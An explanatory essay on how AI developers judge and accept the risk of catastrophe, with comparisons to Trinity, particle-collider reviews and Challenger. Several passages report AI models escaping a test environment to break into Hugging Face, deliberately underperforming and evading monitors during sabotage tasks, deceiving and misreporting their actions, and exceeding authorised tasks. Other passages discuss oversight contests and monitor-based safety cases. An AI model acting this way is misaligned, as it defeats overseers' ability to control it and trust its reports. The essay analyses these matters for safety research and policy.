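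In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and assessed how much a model would contribute to them. If a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one of these outcomes, and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, the company would stop developing it. If the model would help significantly but not make the outcome possible, Meta would not release it until the risk had fallen to "moderate". These rules are clearer than most about what the company would do if the risk were too high. But a model might not meet the "uniquely" condition if other tools could do the same job.

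xAI came closest to putting numbers on its criteria. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the company set as its "risk acceptance criteria" that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects. It also required a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models state things they don't believe when put under pressure. An outsider can check such criteria, which is a real advantage. But neither figure is a probability of catastrophe, and a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass the second. xAI would need a further argument to show why passing these tests keeps the risk of losing control of a model acceptably low.

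### GPT-6 Astra, released with restrictions

The year's first hard case began in early August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company was already dealing with a serious failure from July, when other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

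OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It extended automatic monitoring to all use of Astra that involved tools. If the monitoring raised an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

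OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI also declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model two days later but reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

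OpenAI had some strong evidence for this decision. In tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI backs up these refusals with other safeguards, such as classifiers that detect cyber abuse. It also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models a very hard task, but they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

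But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. In an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

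The risk OpenAI accepted therefore had two parts. Attackers might still get dangerous help from Astra, and Astra might take a harmful action that the monitors missed. The stated criterion was to "sufficiently minimize" risk, with no probability attached. The announcement doesn't name the person who accepted the risk, although under the framework it should have been Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designated. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards could mistakenly stop users' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

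Whether OpenAI followed its own rule about Critical models is debatable. It delayed its largest training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place, and it could fairly describe those requirements as the Critical standard that its framework had left undefined. But it continued smaller-scale work in the meantime. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard and judged that it had met it within about four weeks, while under pressure to release the model it was judging. If it had set the standard a year earlier, it would have found it harder to tailor the standard to the safeguards it already had.

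### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

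The decision is good evidence that a vague criterion does not always lead to release. OpenAI gave up a planned product the day before its annual developers' conference, when announcing one would have been most useful. In its November post, OpenAI describes holding back models such as this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, so it may still release the model later.

OpenAI refused because the model fell short on staying within authorised limits and reporting honestly to the user. Neither is a Tracked Category with its own threshold. Both still matter under the framework, which lets OpenAI defend a model's release by arguing that it reliably follows instructions, and the test results would have weakened that argument. But outsiders can't tell from the company's description what standard the model had to meet or how far short it fell. The reports attribute the decision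 to OpenAI as a whole. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the reasons publicly but didn't say who made the decision.

Jain also said, in a statement reported in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A higher bar for release makes sense for misuse, because a terrorist cannot exploit a model that is never released. It makes less sense for loss of control, which could begin with a model that OpenAI's researchers use to write code and run experiments. Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra from the public removes some of the risk of losing control, but not the part that arises inside OpenAI.

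### Claude Opus 5.5, released at "low" risk

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, it rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in an earlier card. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, so this rating is the one most closely connected with loss of control.

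Publishing the higher risk rating was useful, since a company that wanted only to reassure people could have kept the old one. But a one-step increase on a verbal scale may be trivial or very large. If "very low" covers anything below one in a million and "low" anything up to one in 1,000, the risk could have grown a thousandfold or hardly at all. The US military's matrix has the same problem within each of its classes, but the signatory can at least use its suggested ranges to see roughly how likely an "improbable" accident is.

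A risk rating also doesn't determine whether the risk is acceptable. Someone at Anthropic had to judge that "low" was low enough, given the model's benefits and safeguards, and that judgment needs its own criterion. Without one, a company could move from "very low" to "low" and later to "moderate", with each release seeming only slightly riskier than the last. Setting a maximum risk level in advance would make clear when the company had to stop.

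### How the frameworks compare with older industries

The fullest comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score is accompanied by the passages it rests on, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

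The overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues would also have given credit for a precise description in words, without numbers. They wanted each framework to connect its risk tolerance to a measurable sign of danger, and that sign to a measurable standard for the safeguards. Most frameworks partly defined the signs and standards but barely defined the tolerance,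 so a reader could not check why a given safeguard was enough.

Governance was also weak, although improving it doesn't require the kind of scientific advance needed to measure the chance of losing control of an AI system. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks and airlines have appointed risk officers and auditors for decades.

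The scores are a limited measure of safety. A company may do more or less than it writes down, and the researchers scored whether a commitment existed more than how good it was. They work at SaferAI, which also produced their benchmark, the model framework by Campos and colleagues, so a company with a sound but different approach could lose marks. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, the finding on tolerance depends little on fine scoring judgements, because a stated maximum is fairly easy to find if a document contains one.

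### Why the companies don't give numbers

The companies argue in their defence that the science does not yet support reliable numbers. OpenAI made a version of this argument in September 2026, when it published guidelines for safer training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Stelling and colleagues have some sympathy with this argument, suggesting that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

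The defence is reasonable for estimates. Each frontier model is partly a new kind of machine, with no record of past losses of control. A company that announced a risk of one in 80,000 on such evidence would be claiming precision it didn't have, and might persuade its own board that the risk was under control.

The difficulty of estimating risk is a weaker reason for not stating a tolerance than for not giving an estimate, because a tolerance is a choice about how much danger to impose on the world. A regulator can set a very low limit on the rate of catastrophic failures per flight before anyone knows whether a new aircraft meets it. In the same way, a developer could commit to a maximum yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe while admitting that it could not yet prove its models stayed below that limit. Executives would then have to explain why they were proceeding without the proof.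 This may account for some of the companies' reluctance, since a public number would give regulators and courts something to hold them to. A company could reply that it would be binding itself to a limit that nobody could verify it was meeting, and that rivals who published no limit would carry on as before.

### Risks that fall outside the frameworks

A company can knowingly accept a risk only if someone there is monitoring it. Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations respond to new technologies, argues in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* that the frameworks leave some risks as "orphans" that nobody is clearly responsible for. He compared the safety and legal compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He found that a risk tends to stay in the documents a company writes for itself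 if the company can measure it, the harm is severe enough, someone can audit the response, and managing it doesn't put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage.

Maynard's main example is persuasion, the use of AI models to change what people believe. In 2023, OpenAI tracked this risk on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025, the company stopped tracking it this way because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, and left it to usage policies and investigations that had no published thresholds. In May 2026, much of the same subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that explains how OpenAI's practices fit the legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown. He concludes that regulators had begun to influence which risks the company listed.

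Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it the "safety differential". His evidence comes from company documents, which show what companies wrote better than why they wrote it. OpenAI could answer that a framework for mass-casualty disasters works better if it leaves out lesser harms, and that the company still handled persuasion by other means. The paper is a preprint that Maynard rewrote himself from an earlier version written with Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But anyone can check the sequence of documents, and changes in the risk alone don't easily explain why persuasion disappeared from them and then returned.

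Maynard's argument is mainly about diffuse harms such as manipulation, but requiring risks to be measurable also affects how companies treat loss of control. OpenAI places a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources, resist shutdown and undermine its safeguards among its Research Categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. It says its account of how self-copying models could cause severe harm is not yet mature enough for full tracking. OpenAI's framework still partly covers these risks, because a model that reaches a threshold in a tracked category also needs safeguards against misalignment, and the Critical level for self-improvement exists partly to protect human control. But a model could become much better at resisting shutdown without crossing any threshold that requires OpenAI to stop.

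## Can the remaining risk be estimated well enough to accept?

A person who accepts a risk needs some idea of its size. The retailer's head of customer operations could sign because the analysts had a fair estimate of the chance of a leak, and because the decision would still have made sense if that estimate had been quite wrong. AI companies say they have no comparable estimate for a catastrophe. But physicists and engineers have had to estimate the risk of disasters that had never happened, and their record shows how such estimates go wrong.

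### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a team of experts calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader shouldn't simply adopt this figure. The experts have worked out the chance of disaster if their own argument is sound, and it might not be. Let X stand for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then:

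P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first product is the experts' figure multiplied by the chance that their argument is sound. The second is the risk if their argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose the reader thinks the experts' argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the disaster would have a one in 10,000 chance of happening if it were. Multiplying these gives a one in 10 million chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens adds only about one in a billion, so the total is about one in 10 million, or 100 times the experts' figure. Even if the experts refined their calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

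Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that the chance of a flaw in an expert's risk analysis is higher than one in 1,000. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for 1–2% of the drugs they give, even though a patient's life may depend on it. These rates are only a rough guide, because risk analysts have more time to check their work than hospital staff do, but it would be surprising if analysts were thousands of times more reliable.

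A risk estimate can be wrong because of an error in the calculation, the model or the theory, so checking the arithmetic isn't enough. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one lithium reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about, so he could not have found the mistake by checking his work.

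Doubt about an argument can lower a probability estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go lower, so doubt nearly always raises it. Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might be wrong too. In their example, which sets both unknown probabilities at one in 1,000, the corrected risk is about one in a million. A reader who gave their argument only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

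The formula's weakest term is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, because usually nobody has much idea what it is. A flawed proof that dropping a pencil is safe would not make dropping one dangerous, so the formula raises serious concern only where there is some plausible way for the disaster to happen. For AI there is at least a detailed account of how people could lose control, and some specialists think the chance is several per cent. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, but the argument has a one in 10 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1%. The total risk is then about one in 1,000. The developer could lower it by making the argument more reliable, or by restricting the model so that less could go wrong if the argument failed.

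### How much testing a small number needs

Testing can estimate a risk without much theory, but only if the risk is fairly large. Suppose each trial of a system has the same probability p of failure, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

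Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and a bound of one in a million needs about three million such trials. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in its test based on the Hugging Face break-in. If that test had consisted of 300 runs, the result would still have been compatible with a true attack rate of nearly 1%.

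Even a failure rate of one in a million tasks may be too high. A popular model might carry out a billion tasks, and at that rate it would fail in about 1,000 of them. Most of those failures might be harmless, but the developer would need a separate argument to show that none could start a catastrophe.

The trials also have to represent the conditions in which people will use the system. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation and prompt a released model will meet. He points out that users kept finding new abilities in frontier models for months after release. Attackers search for the one prompt that works, so a random sample of prompts underestimates the danger they pose. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, in which case even three million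 clean trials would not give a useful bound on the risk.

The world's record is much too short to help. If each year since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 counts as a trial, three years without an AI catastrophe support an upper bound of 63% on the annual risk. (This figure comes from the full formula, because the 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few trials.) The models have also changed so much since 2023 that those years are hardly trials of the same system.

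### Trinity and the "three in a million"

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. Their calculations indicated that it couldn't. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case in a report dated August 1946. They assumed the worst where the data were uncertain. They still found that the hot air would always lose more energy through radiation than it gained from fusion, according to the passage reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

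The 1946 report gave no probability. The authors thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which described the model as "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without help, and also called for more research. OpenAI released the model anyway. The comparison of wording is fair, but the 1946 report appeared a year after the Trinity test, so it can't show exactly what evidence the physicists had on the day.

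The number people now associate with the Trinity test came from Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, in an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe was more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives Compton's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

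There may never have been a calculation behind either version. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the project, about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He had earlier written that there was "no chance whatever" of an atomic explosion igniting the atmosphere, according to Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he probably said what it reported and regarded a risk of about three in a million as the most he could accept. If so, Compton chose a limit, which today's AI companies do not do. But he seems to have compared it with an estimate that his own experts would have rejected as meaningless.

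### What went wrong in the collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical clumps of strange matter that might convert every nucleus they touched until they had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of them and stars do not turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. The groups used these facts to calculate upper bounds on the risk.

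Kent showed that both groups had misread their own results. Busza and colleagues wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues obtained a bound of one in 50 million and concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to one in 50 million, so their bound was compatible with the Earth probably being destroyed within that time.

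After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases and declined to judge what risk would be acceptable. According to Kent, the US government had already authorised the experiments partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again. The bounds were only upper limits on the risk that the evidence allowed, and Busza and colleagues thought that theoretical arguments ruled out the disaster altogether. But they made mistakes in explaining what the bounds meant, and officials and the public relied on that explanation.

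The cosmic-ray argument also contained a flaw that nobody noticed until 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so survivors would see a long record of safety even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found a risk of less than one in a trillion a year, so the flaw was harmless. Ord and colleagues still treat it as evidence of how often experts miss something. Dar and colleagues' paper needed about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was supposed to establish.

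Physicists made a stronger safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where the main worry was that it might produce black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued first that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge. In that case, cosmic rays would already have left similar black holes trapped inside the Earth without harming it. And if black holes could be both stable and uncharged, cosmic rays would have produced some that destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument applies if the one before it is wrong, so the case fails only if all three are wrong.

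*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument can support a number that small, because the chance of an error in the physics is much larger. The same work quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who wrote in another context that a prediction of low risk is "meaningless" if the uncertainties in its assumptions are much greater.

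Ord and colleagues thought that even the three arguments together left some risk unaccounted for. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for any estimate of that probability. A physicist could fairly reply that 0.15% is a very high probability to assign to a disaster for which there is no positive evidence. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because of the survivorship problem.

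### Challenger

NASA's managers and engineers gave very different estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, managers told the official inquiry that they had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, asked the engineers, who estimated about one in 100. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) retells the case as a warning about AI.

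Before *Challenger*'s last flight, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, and by the rule of three that record supports an upper bound of only about 12% on the risk per flight. The record was compatible with both estimates, so NASA had to choose between them on other grounds. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

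A specific warning should have stopped the launch. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. The company first recommended a delay, but after a NASA official said he was "appalled", Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Price concludes that the worse the possible harm, the less evidence people should need before taking a warning seriously, and the heavier the burden on whoever wants to dismiss it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

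### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They found that none of the companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or had a process for estimating it. Several have since rewritten their frameworks, but the best-known developers still publish no maximum for the residual risk they would accept.

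Collman and colleagues also object that the companies ignore dangers nobody has identified. They compare the problem to crossing a minefield, where a person should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for the ones they can't detect. The companies' frameworks mostly cover the first of these. Meta considered only catastrophes for which it could trace a causal path and simulate a scenario. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a company should show that a poorly understood risk is small before leaving it out.

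They suggest that a company could account for such dangers by stating, for example, a 5% chance of catastrophe through paths it has not anticipated. In the formula above, this would be a rough value for P(X|not A)P(not A), the part of the risk that comes from being wrong. Anyone can check whether a framework contains such a figure, including a sceptic who may expect the three writers to be harsh because they believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence.

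Researchers outside the companies have begun to estimate the risks numerically. Ziosi and colleagues mention several proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, where analysts trace each path to an accident and estimate the probability of every step. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this approach in nine risk models of different kinds of attack. The researchers divided each attack into stages and asked experts how an AI model with a given score on hacking tests would change the number of attackers, how often they attacked, their chance of success and the damage. Language models playing the part of experts gave further estimates. A computer then combined all the estimates by sampling from them at random many times, which produced a range of outcomes instead of a single figure. In these risk models, AI generally made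 attacks faster and more effective and brought more targets within reach, though the reasons differed from one risk model to another.

SaferAI could compare its estimates with a long history of ordinary cyberattacks. Engineered pandemics offer much less to compare with, so the Forecasting Research Institute relied on judgement in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if those models also had strong protections and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

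This is close to what a risk owner needs, because it compares the risk before and after controls. On these figures, the remaining AI-related risk would be very roughly one in 1,000 a year. But most of the same experts expected models to reach that level of skill only after 2030, and tests indicated that a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. Experts who misjudged a measurable skill may also have misjudged the chance of an epidemic, which can't be measured.

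Estimating the risk of losing control is harder still. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni call for developers to calculate the Compton constant, the probability that the race to build AI more capable than people ends in loss of control, and propose a way to start. Their method treats oversight as a contest between a weaker AI system that supervises and a stronger one that tries to get past it. They rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess and measured how often the weaker side won in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. They then modelled a chain in which each trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one. When the strongest system was 400 Elo points ahead, oversight succeeded in 52% of debates but in only 9% to 14% of the other games.

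Tegmark has put the Compton constant at around 90%, but the games do not establish that figure. Inferring a catastrophe from a lost game requires assuming that the stronger system wants to escape, that supervision is the only thing stopping it, and that skill in these games predicts skill at evading human control. The experiment is more useful for showing how quickly one kind of control weakens as the gap in ability grows, which a developer could measure on its own systems.

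### Safety cases

A safety case can support a decision without reducing the risk to a single number. The developer begins with a precise claim, such as that using a certain model to write the company's code won't lead to a permanent loss of control. It divides this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for missing steps in the argument and for evidence that would undermine a claim.

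For the coding model, the developer might argue that monitors would catch any attempt at sabotage before it did serious harm. Testers could support this by instructing the model to attempt sabotage and counting how often the monitors caught it. The developer would also need to argue that a model acting on its own goals would be no better at hiding sabotage than the model in the test. OpenAI's finding that Astra sometimes got past its internal monitors would count against such a case, and the reviewers would have to ask what else would prevent harm.

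The method shows which claims the conclusion depends on, and the flawed-argument formula applies to all of them. If a safety case had 30 necessary steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 26%. Independent arguments reduce the danger, as they did for the Large Hadron Collider. For AI, these arguments may be less independent than they look, because a false assumption about the model's goals could undermine several at once. Collman and colleagues approve of an earlier Anthropic document that described a safety case as "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe". A developer would have to include its own chance of error in that bound.

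Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, raises a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers start by trying to show how the system could be dangerous. One of her examples is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although it had a safety case. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

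Defenders of safety cases can answer that the Nimrod safety case was done badly, and that a good one includes a serious search for reasons it might fail. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that, for catastrophic risks, one team make the assessment and another try to demonstrate the danger. This answers much of Leveson's objection if the second team is independent and has enough time and access, but less if the developer chooses the reviewers, sets the deadline and decides which objections matter.

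### Is a rough number better than a hidden one?

Collman and colleagues argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is far more useful than no estimate, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different action from a 0.2% chance. A company that goes ahead has in effect judged the risk to be low enough. If it writes down the estimate behind that judgement, other people can ask where it came from and the company can revise it as evidence arrives. NASA's managers might have found it harder to keep believing their estimate of one in 100,000 if they had been required to publish it beside the engineers' estimate of one in 100.

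The precedents also show how a rough number can do harm. People repeated Compton's figure for decades although there was probably no calculation behind it, and the collider bounds reassured people who didn't understand them. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low estimate, and once an official figure exists, its staff may find it harder to argue for a higher one. These are good reasons to publish a range along with the reasoning, the strongest dissent and the names of the estimators. They are weaker reasons to publish nothing, because a company's private estimate is subject to the same pressures and outsiders can't correct it.

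A rough estimate is also better at showing that a risk is too high than that it is low enough. Suppose a developer's limit is a one in a million chance of catastrophe a year. If its assessors put the risk somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 20, the developer knows enough to stop despite the uncertainty. If their range runs from one in a billion to one in 100, the developer can't claim to have met the limit, even though the true risk may be below it. It could accept the risk on this basis only if the upper end of the range were below one in a million after allowing for mistakes in the assessment.

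A stricter limit makes this harder. Kent calculated that the risk of global catastrophe would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to match existing policy on radiation hazards, even with no value placed on future generations. If the loss counted as infinite, no probability above zero would be low enough. An argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed could meet Kent's limit only if the risk in that case were below one in a trillion, which no AI developer could show. Someone who finds Kent's limit too strict can argue for a looser one, but current tests and models of AI risk fall well short of showing that even a limit of one in a million has been met.

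## What changes when a failure cannot be undone?

The retailer's head of customer operations relied on a fair estimate of the risk and on the firm being able to survive a leak, learn from it and repair most of the damage. A larger company with 500 such systems, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $2 million leak, can expect about ten leaks a year. In most years it will have between 4 and 16, so it can set aside roughly $20 million and treat leaks as a running cost. Its losses average out because it makes many similar decisions and no single loss stops it from making more.

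Human extinction cannot average out in this way, because the gains from 49 successful releases can't make up for a disaster at the fiftieth. Nobody would be left to learn from it either, whereas engineers can change an aircraft's design after investigators study a crash. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that risk assessments have to be forward-looking, since judging a company by its results doesn't work when one failure is irreversible and unacceptable. Developers can still learn from smaller failures, as OpenAI did when it built a test from the Hugging Face break-in. But they can't learn much about how a stronger model would take control by studying one too weak to do it.

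Repair also fails after a permanent loss of control, because the people who would fix the fault no longer have the power to do so. Every useful safeguard against an irreversible catastrophe therefore has to work before the point of no return.

### A bet with a good average

Suppose a casino offers a bet that doubles a player's wealth 99% of the time and takes all of it the other 1%. A player who starts with $1,000 has an expected wealth of $1,980 after one play. Every later play also has a positive expected gain, so a player who cared only about expected wealth would never stop.

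The chance of surviving 100 plays is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The expected wealth at that point is about 5 × 10²⁹ times the starting sum, but the surviving 37% of players hold all of it. After 500 plays, fewer than 1% of players have any money left, though the average across all players is even larger.

The danger comes from staking everything. A player who stakes half their wealth each time grows richer more slowly, but a loss leaves them with half their money, so they can keep playing. Even with ten losses in 100 plays, which would be extraordinarily bad luck, they would end up with about seven trillion times their starting sum. A company that releases a model capable of ending human control cannot limit its stake this way, because the release puts all of humanity at risk.

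This bet shows that a person who approves each play on its own merits can end up almost certain to lose everything. Somebody might still reasonably take a 1% chance of ruin once for a large enough prize. AI releases differ from the bet in that their benefits don't double each time and developers can stop after any release.

### How small risks add up

Cumulative risk is the total probability of at least one disaster over a series of decisions. If each decision has a probability p of disaster, the chance of getting through one safely is 1 − p. For n independent decisions, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

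Cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If decision-makers accept a 2% risk of disaster at each of 35 releases, the total chance of disaster is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 51%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, and Häggström uses this kind of accumulation to warn against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If 2% were acceptable for one company's next model, it would presumably be acceptable for the model after that and for every rival's models too. Five companies that each released two models a year would reach 35 releases in three and a half years.

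Some risks build up over time rather than with each release. Gan (2026) presents an economic model of slowing AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and measures such a risk by its hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe if one hasn't happened already. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

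The first formula can also convert a limit on total risk into a limit for each decision. To keep the total risk below 1% over 50 equally risky decisions, each decision can carry a risk of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. For small risks, this is nearly the same as dividing the total by the number of decisions.

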